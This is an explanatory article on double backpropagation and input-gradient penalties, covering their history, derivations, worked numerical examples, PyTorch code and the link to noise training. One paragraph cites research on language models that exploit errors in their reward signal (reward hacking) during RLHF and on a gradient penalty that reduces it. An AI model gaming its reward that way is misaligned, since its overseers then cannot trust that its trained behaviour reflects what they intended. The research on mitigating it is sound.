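# Double backpropagation and input-gradient regularisation in neural networks

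## What an input gradient is, and what it means to penalise it

Double backpropagation trains a neural network by adding to the ordinary training loss a penalty on the gradient of that loss with respect to the network's input, so that a small change in the input changes the output less. Drucker and Le Cun (1991) introduced it in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* to raise accuracy on characters outside the training data. Others have since reinvented it several times, including Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, who discovered most of the earlier versions only after their own was working, because the papers rarely cite one another. The wider family, which includes penalties with other norms or on other outputs, is called input-gradient regularisation. Regularisation is any addition to training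 that discourages solutions that fit the training data but behave badly elsewhere.

### Two gradients of one loss

A classifier takes an input x, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this with a sequence of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets (the biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function (the activation). The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). The loss L measures how far these probabilities are from the correct answer. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. It is close to zero for a confident correct answer and grows without limit as that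 probability approaches zero.

Training adjusts a network's weights to make the average loss small. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the loss L back through the layers to compute the derivative of L with respect to every weight, with the data held fixed. An optimiser then moves each weight slightly against its derivative, and the process repeats.

The backward pass need not stop at the first layer's weights. One step further on, it yields the derivative of the loss with respect to each input value, this time with the weights held fixed. That vector is the input gradient, ∇ₓL, and for an image it has one entry per pixel value. Its meaning comes from a Taylor expansion, which Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, write out for a general model. For a small change Δx in the input,

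L(x + Δx) = L(x) + ∇ₓL · Δx + terms of order ‖Δx‖².

A large entry of the input gradient marks a pixel where a slight change changes the loss a lot. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that people use these gradients both to explain predictions, since the gradient gives a linear approximation to the model near x, and to construct attacks on the model.

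### Jacobians, norms and Lipschitz constants

The loss is a single number, so its input gradient is a vector. A network with m outputs and n input values has m such vectors, and stacked as rows they form the Jacobian J, an m-by-n matrix. Its outputs may be the probabilities or the logits. With J taken on the logits and the label y written as a vector with 1 in the true class and 0 elsewhere, Varga and colleagues derive a compact formula for the cross-entropy loss:

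∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y).

The input gradient is therefore the sum of the rows of the Jacobian, each multiplied by the network's current error, p − y, on that class. It can be small because the logits barely respond to the input or because the errors are small. Many of the later problems with the method stem from the second case.

To penalise a vector one needs a measure of its size. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares (ordinary length), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For a matrix, the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Every norm also has a dual, which gives the largest first-order change that a perturbation of unit size can cause:

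‖g‖\* = the maximum of g · δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, as in ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 1, the best δ has entries of ±1 that match the signs of the entries of g, and δ·g equals the ℓ1 norm of g, so ℓ1 is dual to ℓ∞. In general, ℓp is dual to ℓq when 1/p + 1/q = 1. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) estimates the damage from an attack, to first order, as the attack's size times the dual norm of the input gradient.

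The Lipschitz constant describes a network over a whole region rather than at one point. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in the region. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, define it for a network Φ with one output as the supremum of |Φ(x) − Φ(y)| / ‖x − y‖ₚ over all pairs of distinct inputs. The dual norm of ∇Φ at any point is a lower bound on this constant. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network.

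An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant guarantees that sufficiently small changes to the input cannot alter a network's decision. Suppose a two-class network decides by the sign of Φ. If |Φ(x)| = s and the Lipschitz constant is at most C, then no change to x smaller than s/C can alter the decision. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) sets out this result, along with the common complaint that forcing C down may restrict the network too much. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which first showed that small perturbations can change a deep network's decision, gives upper bounds for an image classifier but warns that a large bound does not prove that harmful perturbations exist. A small gradient at the training points gives no guarantee, since it bounds the Lipschitz constant only from below. Penalising the gradient takes little computation and is a local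 substitute for controlling the Lipschitz constant, which is hard to compute.

### The penalised objective

In modern notation the double-backpropagation objective, averaged over the training examples, is

L + λ‖∇ₓL‖₂².

Ross and Doshi-Velez write it in this form with cross-entropy as L, whereas the original used a squared error. The weight λ balances the penalty against the loss, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training. With a very large λ, training favours a useless network whose output never changes, because its input gradient is zero everywhere. Variants replace the squared ℓ2 norm with another norm, or penalise the gradient of the logits or the probabilities instead of the loss.

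To update the weights, the optimiser needs the weight gradient of a penalty that already contains an input gradient. Software computes this by backpropagating through the backward pass, which *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) describes as two passes of automatic differentiation. This is why the method is called double backpropagation. The name originally referred to the squared-norm penalty but now also refers to the computation itself. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, uses it for any loss that contains derivatives with respect to the input.

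Weight decay, a much more common penalty, adds λ‖w‖² to the loss and so acts directly on the size of the weights. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, proved that in a linear network it selects the smallest weight vector that solves the problem, which removes irrelevant components, and that at the right strength it also suppresses some of the noise in the training targets. *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes weight decay as almost essential to training.

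The Jacobian of a single linear layer is its weight matrix, so, as Varga and colleagues note, a squared Frobenius penalty on the Jacobian of the logits is exactly weight decay for such a layer. The equivalence fails for nonlinear networks, because large weights need not mean large derivatives. A sigmoid unit (one with an S-shaped response) with a huge weight is almost flat over most of its input range and extremely steep near the middle, but weight decay penalises the weight equally wherever the data fall. Flake and Pearlmutter saw double backpropagation as a combination of weight decay and training on noisy inputs. It needs no random sampling, and it acts on the derivatives directly.

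A penalty on ‖∇_w L‖², the gradient with respect to the *weights*, is easily confused with an input-gradient penalty because both are called "gradient regularisation". Its aim is a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights in any direction leave the loss about the same. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that the finite steps of gradient descent already favour such minima without an explicit penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a weight-gradient penalty when training language models by reinforcement learning. They argue that a model that exploits errors in its reward signal has often settled on a sharp peak of that signal. Their penalty did better than the standard method of keeping the model close to its starting point.

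The gradients with respect to weights and inputs are still related, through the first layer. Let that layer compute a = W₁x, and let u be the derivative of some output f with respect to a. The chain rule gives ∇f = u xᵀ for the first-layer weights and ∇ₓf = W₁ᵀu for the input, with the same u in both. It follows that

‖∇ₓf‖₂ ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖u xᵀ‖ / ‖x‖₂,

where ‖W₁‖ is the most by which W₁ can stretch a vector. Flatness in the weights therefore limits the input gradient at the training points, provided that the first layer's weights stay moderate and the input is not close to zero. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) builds on this link, and in its experiments large learning rates and small batches tended to lead to solutions where both gradients were small. Ordinary training may thus provide some input smoothness for free, though nobody set its level.

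### A worked example

The simplest useful example is a logistic unit, a single-layer classifier with two classes. It computes a score w · x + b and converts it into the probability of class 1, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b))). In this example, the weights are w = (3, −4), the bias is b = 0, the input is x = (0.2, 0.1) and the true label is y = 1.

The score is 3 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.2, which gives p ≈ 0.550, so the unit classifies the input correctly, but only narrowly. The loss is −ln 0.550 ≈ 0.598. The two-class version of the formula above, (p − y)w, gives an input gradient of −0.450 × (3, −4) ≈ (−1.35, 1.80). Lowering the first input value or raising the second would increase the loss. The gradient's ℓ2 norm is 0.450 × 5 ≈ 2.25, its ℓ1 norm is 0.450 × 7 ≈ 3.15, and the double-backpropagation penalty before multiplication by λ is 2.25² ≈ 5.07.

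The table shows how three changes to the unit affect each kind of penalty. The weight gradient here is (p − y)x, which covers the two weights but not the bias. The last column gives the ℓ2 distance from x to the nearest point where the decision flips, |w · x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

| Unit | Loss | ‖w‖² | ‖∇_w L‖² | ‖∇ₓL‖² | Distance to flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = (3, −4), b = 0 | 0.598 | 25 | 0.0101 | 5.07 | 0.04 |
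| w = (1.5, −2), b = 0 | 0.644 | 6.25 | 0.0113 | 1.41 | 0.04 |
| w = (3, −4), b = 3 | 0.040 | 25 | 0.00008 | 0.038 | 0.64 |
| w = (120, −160), b = 0 | 0.0003 | 40,000 | under 0.00001 | 0.0045 | 0.04 |

Halving the weights cuts the input-gradient penalty by almost three quarters and slightly increases the loss. With λ = 0.1, the whole objective drops from about 1.10 to 0.79. Setting the bias to 3 while keeping the original weights improves the fit and nearly eliminates the penalty, because the factor p − y becomes close to zero. Multiplying the original weights by 40 also improves the fit and nearly eliminates the penalty, but the decision still flips at a distance of 0.04, and a weight-decay penalty would be 1,600 times its original value. Only the bias change moves this input further from the boundary, but the input-gradient penalty is close to zero for both the bias change and the larger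 weights, so it can't be used on its own to distinguish them.

*L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats an early objection that, with a squared-error loss, the penalty has little or no effect once the classification is good, and proposes penalising the gradient of each output instead of the gradient of the loss. For the logistic unit in the first row, a penalty on the gradient of the score would be ‖w‖² = 25 however well the unit fits.

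### What people wanted from a small gradient

Most work on input gradients since 2014 concerns deliberate attacks. An adversarial example is an input z that lies within a stated distance ε of a correctly classified input x, in a stated norm, and that the network misclassifies. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack.

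In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute its input gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most query it and read its outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes transferred attacks as a way around this limit. The attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full knowledge, and tries the resulting examples on the target.

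Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, returns the result to the allowed region around x, and repeats. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks to minimise the average of the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can produce, using PGD to search for that perturbation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, for a logistic unit, adversarial training acts like an ℓ1 penalty that can disappear once predictions are confident enough, much as the input-gradient penalty does in the table.

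PGD can fail to find adversarial examples even when a network is not robust, for instance because the step size is wrong or the loss gradient has vanished. To address this, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which combines four tuning-free attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, another white-box attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which only queries the model. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, and for 13 of them robust accuracy fell more than 10% below the published figure.

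In 1991, Drucker and Le Cun penalised the input gradient to improve generalisation, that is, to reduce errors on new data. The contractive auto-encoder of 2011 penalised the derivatives of a network's internal representation so that its features would vary little with the input. In 2017, a gradient penalty helped stabilise generative training in which one network produces images and a second judges them. Robustness to attack later became the most common reason for using such penalties. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues consider it, in a sense, the original reason, since Drucker and Le Cun had already argued that a classifier should respond less to small disturbances of its input.

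## Double backpropagation in 1991 and 1992: the algorithm and the digit experiments

The first papers on double backpropagation were about character recognition. Harris Drucker of Monmouth College and Yann LeCun of AT&T Bell Laboratories presented the method at an IEEE workshop on neural networks for signal processing, which opened in Princeton on 30 September 1991. They tried to improve results on test data by making the output nearly insensitive to small changes in the input. LeCun's research page lists a second 1991 paper on the method. He writes there that double backpropagation makes the learned function smoother and therefore more robust to small distortions of the input.

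Two scans of the same letter differ slightly in many pixel values, because the ink is darker in one or an edge falls differently across the pixel grid. A network that fits the first scan closely may still respond differently to the second. If its output is nearly flat around the first scan, it gives both the same answer. This argument covers only small changes to each pixel. Shifting a thin stroke by its own width turns black pixels white and white pixels black, and the derivative at the original image is a poor guide to the effect of such a large change.

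A more direct way to get the same behaviour is to add distorted copies of each character to the training set. Each copy then needs its own forward and backward pass, and someone has to choose which distortions to include. Demyanov, Bailey and colleagues (2015) add in *Invariant Backpropagation* that generating such copies is not always possible. Probing every pixel of a 16-by-16 image separately would take 256 copies, whereas a single backward pass computes the input gradient, which contains all 256 derivatives.

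### The energy function

The longer account of the method is a journal article, Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, which uses the word "energy" for the quantity that training minimises. The energy has two parts: the usual error term of backpropagation, and an additional term that is a function of the Jacobian. As Ross and Doshi-Velez and Flake and Pearlmutter describe it, this is the penalised objective with a squared error as the loss. For one training example, the energy is

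E + λ‖∇ₓE‖₂², with E = ½‖f(x) − y‖₂²,

where f(x) is the vector of network outputs and y the vector of targets. The factor ½ is a convention that simplifies the derivatives.

As with cross-entropy, the output errors weight the rows of the Jacobian. With J taken on the outputs,

∇ₓE = Jᵀ(f(x) − y),

so the penalty depends on the Jacobian only through one weighted sum. This is less than the stated aim, which was that the outputs themselves should not change. Suppose a network has two outputs, with errors of 0.1 and −0.1, and both outputs rise equally fast when some pixel gets brighter. The two contributions to the input gradient cancel, and the penalty is zero for that pixel although both outputs are moving. The loss does not change to first order, because one output moves away from its target exactly as fast as the other approaches its own. Demyanov and colleagues made the general point when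 they reinvented the method: a loss that is robust to input changes does not imply predictions that are.

### What the experiments found

The 1991 abstract reports better generalisation in character recognition. The 1992 abstract reports a significant improvement across different architectures and test sets, especially for architectures that already performed very well with ordinary backpropagation. Neither abstract gives error rates, so they don't show how large the improvement was.

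Drucker and Le Cun found the largest gains in networks whose architecture already suited the task. This is surprising, because one might expect a regulariser to help most where a badly chosen network overfits. The result suggests that the penalty provided something that a well-chosen architecture did not.

They also found that the penalty produced smaller weights than ordinary backpropagation did, so the units spent more time in their linear region. Units at the time typically had S-shaped activations such as tanh, which are nearly linear around zero, and small weights keep a unit's input close to zero.

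Training could instead have reduced the penalty by making the weights so large that the units saturated. The units would then be on the flat parts of their activation curves at the training characters, and the steep parts would lie between those characters. The smaller weights are indirect evidence that Drucker and Le Cun's networks also became smoother between the training characters.

Later papers differ on how many hidden layers the original work covered. Varga and colleagues write that slow hardware and the lack of software for symbolic differentiation restricted the experiments to networks with two hidden layers, which they elsewhere call 3-layer networks. Etmann writes that the 1992 article derives the formulas only for a network with one hidden layer. Both may be right, since Varga and colleagues are describing the experiments and Etmann the derivation. The label "3-layer" could mean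 one hidden layer or two, depending on whether the input counts as a layer. The abstracts don't give the number of layers.

### The backward pass as more layers

Ordinary backpropagation works because the loss is computed by a chain of simple steps. The penalty is computed by a longer chain, in which the forward pass computes the loss, the backward pass computes the input gradient from it, and a final step sums the squares of the gradient's entries. Demyanov and colleagues describe the backward pass as a reverse network. Its input is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, its output is the input gradient, and its layers reuse the original network's weights in the opposite order. Joining the two networks gives one of twice the depth, and backpropagation through it yields the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights. Etmann credits the 1992 article with this view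 and works out the rules for any number of layers.

Each weight matrix appears twice in the extended network, once in each half, so its gradient is a sum of two terms. The halves are also connected at every layer, because the backward pass multiplies by the slope of each activation function, which depends on a value from the forward pass.

The rules below apply to a network with L layers and activation function σ, whose first and second derivatives are σ′ and σ″. The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication.

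**Pass 1: forward.** Start with x₀ = x and compute, for j = 1 up to L,

zⱼ = Wⱼxⱼ₋₁ + bⱼ,  xⱼ = σ(zⱼ).

**Pass 2: backward.** Let rⱼ be the derivative of E with respect to xⱼ, and sⱼ its derivative with respect to zⱼ. For the squared error the starting value is r_L = x_L − y. Then, for j = L down to 1,

sⱼ = σ′(zⱼ) ⊙ rⱼ,  rⱼ₋₁ = Wⱼᵀsⱼ.

The last result, r₀, is the input gradient, and the penalty is R = ‖r₀‖₂². Ordinary training does not need r₀, so it stops after computing s₁.

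**Pass 3: backward through the backward pass.** Pass 2 ran from the output to the input, so its reverse runs from the input to the output. Let qⱼ be the derivative of R with respect to rⱼ, and hⱼ its derivative with respect to sⱼ. The starting value is q₀ = 2r₀, and for j = 1 up to L,

hⱼ = Wⱼqⱼ₋₁,  qⱼ = σ′(zⱼ) ⊙ hⱼ.

This looks like a forward pass without biases, in which each unit multiplies its input by a fixed slope instead of applying the activation.

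**Pass 4: backward through the forward pass.** The penalty also depends on the values from pass 1, through the activation slopes and the output errors. Let ηⱼ be the derivative of R with respect to zⱼ, and γⱼ its derivative with respect to xⱼ. For j = L down to 1,

ηⱼ = σ″(zⱼ) ⊙ rⱼ ⊙ hⱼ + σ′(zⱼ) ⊙ γⱼ,  γⱼ₋₁ = Wⱼᵀηⱼ.

With the squared error, r_L changes one for one with x_L, so the starting value is γ_L = q_L. For a softmax output with cross-entropy, Etmann's rule gives the last layer's value directly: η_L = p ⊙ h_L − (p · h_L)p, where p is the vector of probabilities.

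The first term of ηⱼ contains the activation's second derivative because pass 2 computed sⱼ = σ′(zⱼ) ⊙ rⱼ, and the slope σ′(zⱼ) changes with zⱼ at the rate σ″(zⱼ). The factor hⱼ converts the resulting change in sⱼ into a change in the penalty. The second term is the ordinary backpropagation rule, applied to R instead of E.

The two occurrences of each weight matrix now give the two terms of its gradient:

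∂R/∂Wⱼ = sⱼqⱼ₋₁ᵀ + ηⱼxⱼ₋₁ᵀ,  ∂R/∂bⱼ = ηⱼ.

Training adds λ times these to the usual gradients, which are sⱼxⱼ₋₁ᵀ for the weights and sⱼ for the biases. The usual gradients take almost no extra computation, since pass 2 has already computed every sⱼ. The biases do not appear in the backward pass, so the penalty affects them only through pass 4.

For ReLU, σ″ is zero wherever it exists, so the first term of ηⱼ disappears in the hidden layers. Pass 4 is still necessary because the output errors depend on the weights with any activation.

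### The four passes on a small network

The example is a two-layer network, f(x) = v · tanh(wx), with a tanh unit of weight w, a linear output of weight v and no biases. The loss is E = ½(f − y)², with x = w = y = 1 and v = 2. At z₁ = wx = 1, the tanh has the value 0.762, the slope 0.420 and the second derivative −0.640. The table lists what each pass computes, in order.

| Pass | Values |
|---|---|
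| 1. Forward | z₁ = 1, x₁ = 0.762, x₂ = f = 1.523 |
| 2. Backward | r₂ = s₂ = 0.523, r₁ = 1.046, s₁ = 0.439, r₀ = 0.439 |
| 3. Backward through the backward pass | q₀ = 0.879, h₁ = 0.879, q₁ = 0.369, h₂ = q₂ = 0.738 |
| 4. Backward through the forward pass | γ₂ = η₂ = 0.738, γ₁ = 1.476, η₁ = 0.032 |

The input gradient is 0.439 and the penalty is its square, 0.193. The gradient of the penalty with respect to w is

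s₁q₀ + η₁x₀ = 0.386 + 0.032 = 0.418,

and with respect to v it is s₂q₁ + η₂x₁ = 0.193 + 0.562 = 0.755. A direct check confirms the first figure: raising w from 1 to 1.001 raises the penalty from 0.193117 to 0.193535, which is 0.418 times the change in w.

η₁ is small because two large effects nearly cancel. Increasing w pushes the output further above its target, and the larger error raises the penalty at a rate of 0.620. It also moves the tanh unit towards saturation, where the slope is lower, and this reduces the penalty at a rate of 0.588. The second effect is the σ″ term. Without it, the gradient with respect to w would be 1.006, more than twice the true value.

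Once w is large enough, increasing it further lowers the penalty because the unit saturates. With v fixed at 2, the penalty rises from 0.193 at w = 1 to 0.239 at w = 1.2, but falls to 0.069 by w = 2. Beyond the peak, minimising the penalty alone would increase w and saturate the unit, and only the ordinary loss, which grows as f moves further above 1, counteracts this. Double backpropagation therefore need not have produced the small weights and nearly linear units that Drucker and Le Cun observed.

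When the example starts from w = 1, it behaves as theirs did. One ordinary gradient step, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes the weights to w = 0.956 and v = 1.960. The input gradient falls to 0.383, but only because the error is smaller. The slope of the output, ∂f/∂x, rises from 0.840 to 0.841. With the penalty included at λ = 1, the same learning rate gives w = 0.914 and v = 1.885. The input gradient falls to 0.298, and the slope of the output also falls, to 0.822. The penalised step is longer, but an ordinary step of equal length would have reduced the slope only to 0.836. Both weights shrink more than in the ordinary step, and the tanh unit ends up in a more linear part of its range.

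### A second derivation, and a shortcut that leaves something out

Flake and Pearlmutter reached an equivalent procedure by a different route. Their algorithm, J-prop, rests on the fact that the order of differentiation does not matter. To find how the squared input gradient changes with the weights, one can instead ask how the ordinary weight gradient changes as the input moves:

∂/∂W ½‖∇ₓE‖₂² = d/dτ [∂E/∂W at the input x + τg], evaluated at τ = 0,

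where g is the input gradient at x and stays fixed while τ varies. J-prop runs a normal forward and backward pass to obtain g. It then runs a second forward and backward pass that records, for every quantity in the first two, how fast it changes as the input moves along g. This too makes four passes, and the result is exact, with no small step size to choose.

As published, J-prop starts its last pass from zero, which is correct if the penalty applies to a fixed combination of the outputs. In double backpropagation, the outputs are weighted by their errors, which change with the input, so the last pass has to start from the errors' rate of change. The starting value γ_L = q_L serves the same purpose in Etmann's rules.

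J-prop can also train a network towards derivatives other than zero. Flake and Pearlmutter trained a network of ten tanh units on 100 points, using only the derivative of an unknown function and not its values. The derivative was 3cos(3x) + 5cos(10x). After about 100 iterations the network matched the derivative very closely but the function itself poorly. Training on derivatives alone determines the slopes of the output but not its overall level. Double backpropagation likewise depends on the ordinary loss to set that level.

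Loss Invariant Backpropagation, the method of Demyanov and colleagues, uses three passes. It runs the usual forward and backward passes, sends the derivative of the penalty forward through the network, and then computes the weight gradients. In the notation above, this gives sⱼqⱼ₋₁ᵀ and omits ηⱼxⱼ₋₁ᵀ, as if the activation slopes and the output errors did not depend on the weights. In the tanh example, the result is close for w (0.386 instead of 0.418) but much too small for v (0.193 instead of 0.755). Their experiments used ReLU in the hidden layers, where the slopes contribute nothing to the omitted term, but the output errors still do, so their results are for an approximation to double backpropagation.

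### The same computation in modern code

Varga and colleagues write that Drucker and Le Cun had to work out the gradients tediously by hand. Automatic differentiation has since made this unnecessary. The software records each operation as it runs and applies the chain rule to the record, and a backward pass consists of operations that it can record like any others. In 2017 Varga and colleagues needed two lines of TensorFlow for the penalty. A complete training step in PyTorch, another widely used library, looks like this, up to the update of the weights:

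```python
x.requires_grad_(True)
loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x), y, reduction="sum")
(g,) = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x, create_graph=True)
total = (loss + lam * g.square().sum()) / len(x)
total.backward()
```

The first line enables derivatives with respect to the input. The second runs pass 1, and the third runs pass 2 as far as the input gradient. Setting `create_graph=True` makes the library record pass 2 as it runs. Without it, `g` would be a plain array of numbers, and the penalty would have no effect on the weights. The last line runs passes 3 and 4 and adds the ordinary weight gradient. With the tanh network and its squared error in place of the classifier, backpropagating from the penalty alone gives gradients of 0.418 for w and 0.755 for v.

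The code sums the loss over the batch and divides only at the end. If the loss were already an average over N examples, each example's input gradient would be N times too small and its square N² times too small. The sum of those squares would be N times smaller than the intended average, so the effective λ would depend on the batch size. The code is also correct only if the examples in a batch do not affect one another's outputs. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each value using statistics of the whole batch, breaks this condition during training, so each row of `g` also includes the effect of one image on the losses of the others.

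## Noise, tangent directions and smoothing theory in the 1990s

The obvious alternative to double backpropagation was to train on distorted copies of each example, and the simplest distortion is random noise. Each time an example is used, the training program adds a new random vector to its input and leaves its target unchanged. The network is then trained on many nearby inputs with the same target, so a sharp spike at the original input does little to reduce the training error. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) concluded that small input noise has the same effect as a Tikhonov penalty on the first derivatives of the network's outputs. Tikhonov regularisation adds an integral of a function's squared derivatives to the error.

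### Expanding the noisy loss

Let the noise ξ have mean zero and independent entries of variance η². For output k, write eₖ = fₖ(x) − yₖ for the error, gₖ for the output's gradient (row k of the Jacobian J) and Hₖ for its matrix of second derivatives. To second order in the noise,

fₖ(x + ξ) − yₖ ≈ eₖ + gₖ · ξ + ½ ξᵀHₖξ,

and the square of this, again to second order, is

eₖ² + 2eₖ(gₖ · ξ) + (gₖ · ξ)² + eₖ ξᵀHₖξ.

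Now average over the noise. The second term vanishes because ξ has mean zero. The third becomes η²‖gₖ‖², since products of two different noise entries average to zero. In the fourth, only the diagonal of Hₖ contributes, which gives η²eₖ∇²fₖ, where ∇²fₖ is the sum of the output's second derivatives with respect to each input value. Summing over the outputs and halving, as in E = ½‖f(x) − y‖₂², gives

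average noisy loss ≈ E + (η²/2)‖J‖_F² + (η²/2) Σₖ eₖ∇²fₖ.

The middle term penalises the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. (Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on the last term, which Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, repeat. The algebra above does not produce it.)

The weight gradient of the last term takes a lot of computation. The term also has no lower bound, because even a small error gives a large negative value when multiplied by a huge curvature of the opposite sign. An optimiser that minimised the formula directly could therefore keep lowering the total by increasing the curvature.

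Bishop removed the term by averaging over the targets as well. Suppose there are enough data that the same input x occurs with many different targets. The average of eₖ at x is then fₖ(x) minus the mean target. Without noise, a flexible enough network that minimises the squared error outputs this mean, so the average error is zero. Small noise shifts the best output by only order η². Since the term already has a factor of η², it is of order η⁴ at the minimum and therefore negligible, even if the individual errors are large.

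### The dropped term still moves the minimum

Bishop inferred that the noisy loss and the Jacobian-penalised loss have the same minimiser to order η², but this does not follow. The location of a minimum depends on the slopes of the terms in the loss. The term Bishop dropped is tiny at the minimum, but its slope there is of order η², as large as the slope of the term he kept.

Suppose the target is sin x, the inputs cover the line evenly, and the model is f(x) = a sin x, where only a is adjustable. *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs* (Reed and Marks, 1999) shows that, for evenly distributed inputs, noise training fits the model to the target convolved with the noise, which is the target averaged over the noise around each point. For Gaussian noise this gives a = exp(−η²/2), which is 0.956 when η = 0.3. Minimising the error with both terms of the expansion, (a − 1)² + η²a, gives a = 1 −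 η²/2 = 0.955, close to the exact value. Minimising it with only the Jacobian term, (a − 1)² + η²a², gives a = 1/(1 + η²) = 0.917. The Jacobian penalty therefore flattens the wave nearly twice as much as the noise does, and halving its weight brings a back to 0.957.

Jacobsen and colleagues instead drop the term by assuming that the network fits every training target exactly, which makes each eₖ zero. The same objection applies, since a slight change in the output would make the term nonzero in proportion to the curvature. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, derived the objectives separately and described the penalties from input noise as "related to, but distinct from" those of regularisation. Small noise does favour smooth outputs, but it is not equivalent to the Jacobian penalty.

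### Fitted and unfitted examples

Double backpropagation with a squared error penalises ‖Jᵀ(f − y)‖₂², whereas the main term from noise is ‖J‖_F². Suppose a network with two inputs and two outputs has the same Jacobian J, with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), at two training examples. It fits the first example exactly and misses the second by 0.5 on each output. The noise term is then 25 at both examples, while the double backpropagation penalty is 0 at the first and 6.25 at the second.

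| Example | f − y | Noise: ‖J‖_F² | Double backpropagation: ‖Jᵀ(f − y)‖₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 |
| Unfitted | (0.5, −0.5) | 25 | 6.25 |

The outputs are equally sensitive at both examples, so the noise term penalises them equally, whereas the double backpropagation penalty is zero at the fitted one. In general, the double backpropagation penalty is at most 2E‖J‖_F², so it shrinks as the loss does.

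How much the two penalties differ depends on the targets. If the target for each output varies independently around its mean with variance s², even the best possible network has errors, and its double-backpropagation penalty averages s²‖J‖_F². The two penalties therefore differ only by a constant factor in the noisy-data setting of Bishop's argument. On clean images with unambiguous labels, a flexible network can drive its errors to zero. The double-backpropagation penalty then vanishes, while training with input noise still penalises the Jacobian.

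The gap between noise injection and double backpropagation is narrower with cross-entropy. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derive the main noise term as (η²/2) tr(JᵀHJ), where J is now the Jacobian of the logits and H = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to them. H is also the average of (p − y)(p − y)ᵀ over labels y drawn from the network's output probabilities p. The noise term is thus the double-backpropagation penalty averaged over these labels, while double backpropagation uses only the true label.

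For a logistic unit, the trace is p(1 − p)‖w‖², whereas the double backpropagation penalty is (p − y)²‖w‖². When the unit is confident and correct, the trace shrinks in proportion to the probability assigned to the wrong class, and the double backpropagation penalty shrinks in proportion to the square of that probability. In the earlier logistic example, double backpropagation slightly favoured multiplying the weights by 40 over raising the bias, although only the higher bias moved the input away from the decision boundary. The noise term is 13.4 for the large weights and 0.94 for the higher bias, so it correctly favours the higher bias. Still larger weights would eventually make this term shrink towards zero too.

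### Large noise and few samples

Actual noise penalises the large weights more than its second-order approximation does. With a standard deviation of 0.1 on each input value, the expansion gives an average loss of 0.067 for the unit with weights (120, −160). The true average is about 4.6, because the noise moves the input across the boundary about a third of the time, and the unit then assigns high probability to the wrong class. For the unit with the higher bias, the expansion and the true average agree at about 0.045. Whether noise is small depends on the distance over which the network's response changes, so the same noise can be small for one network and large for another. *Noise Injection*, an article on the theory of the method, treats Gaussian noise as heat diffusion applied to the cost function and argues from this that the quality of the Taylor approximation depends on how smooth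 the network is globally.

Some kinds of noise have no small-noise regime. Dropout, for example, sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. Researchers had used Bishop's expansion to explain dropout as a squared penalty on the weights, but *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) shows that the Taylor series on which this explanation depends does not converge.

Bishop's argument also needs a large data set. For a finite one, Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, had already derived the function that noise training approximates:

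m(x) = Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h) yᵢ / Σⱼ K((x − xⱼ)/h),

where K is the density of the noise and h its scale. This is kernel regression, a weighted average of all the training targets in which nearby examples count most.

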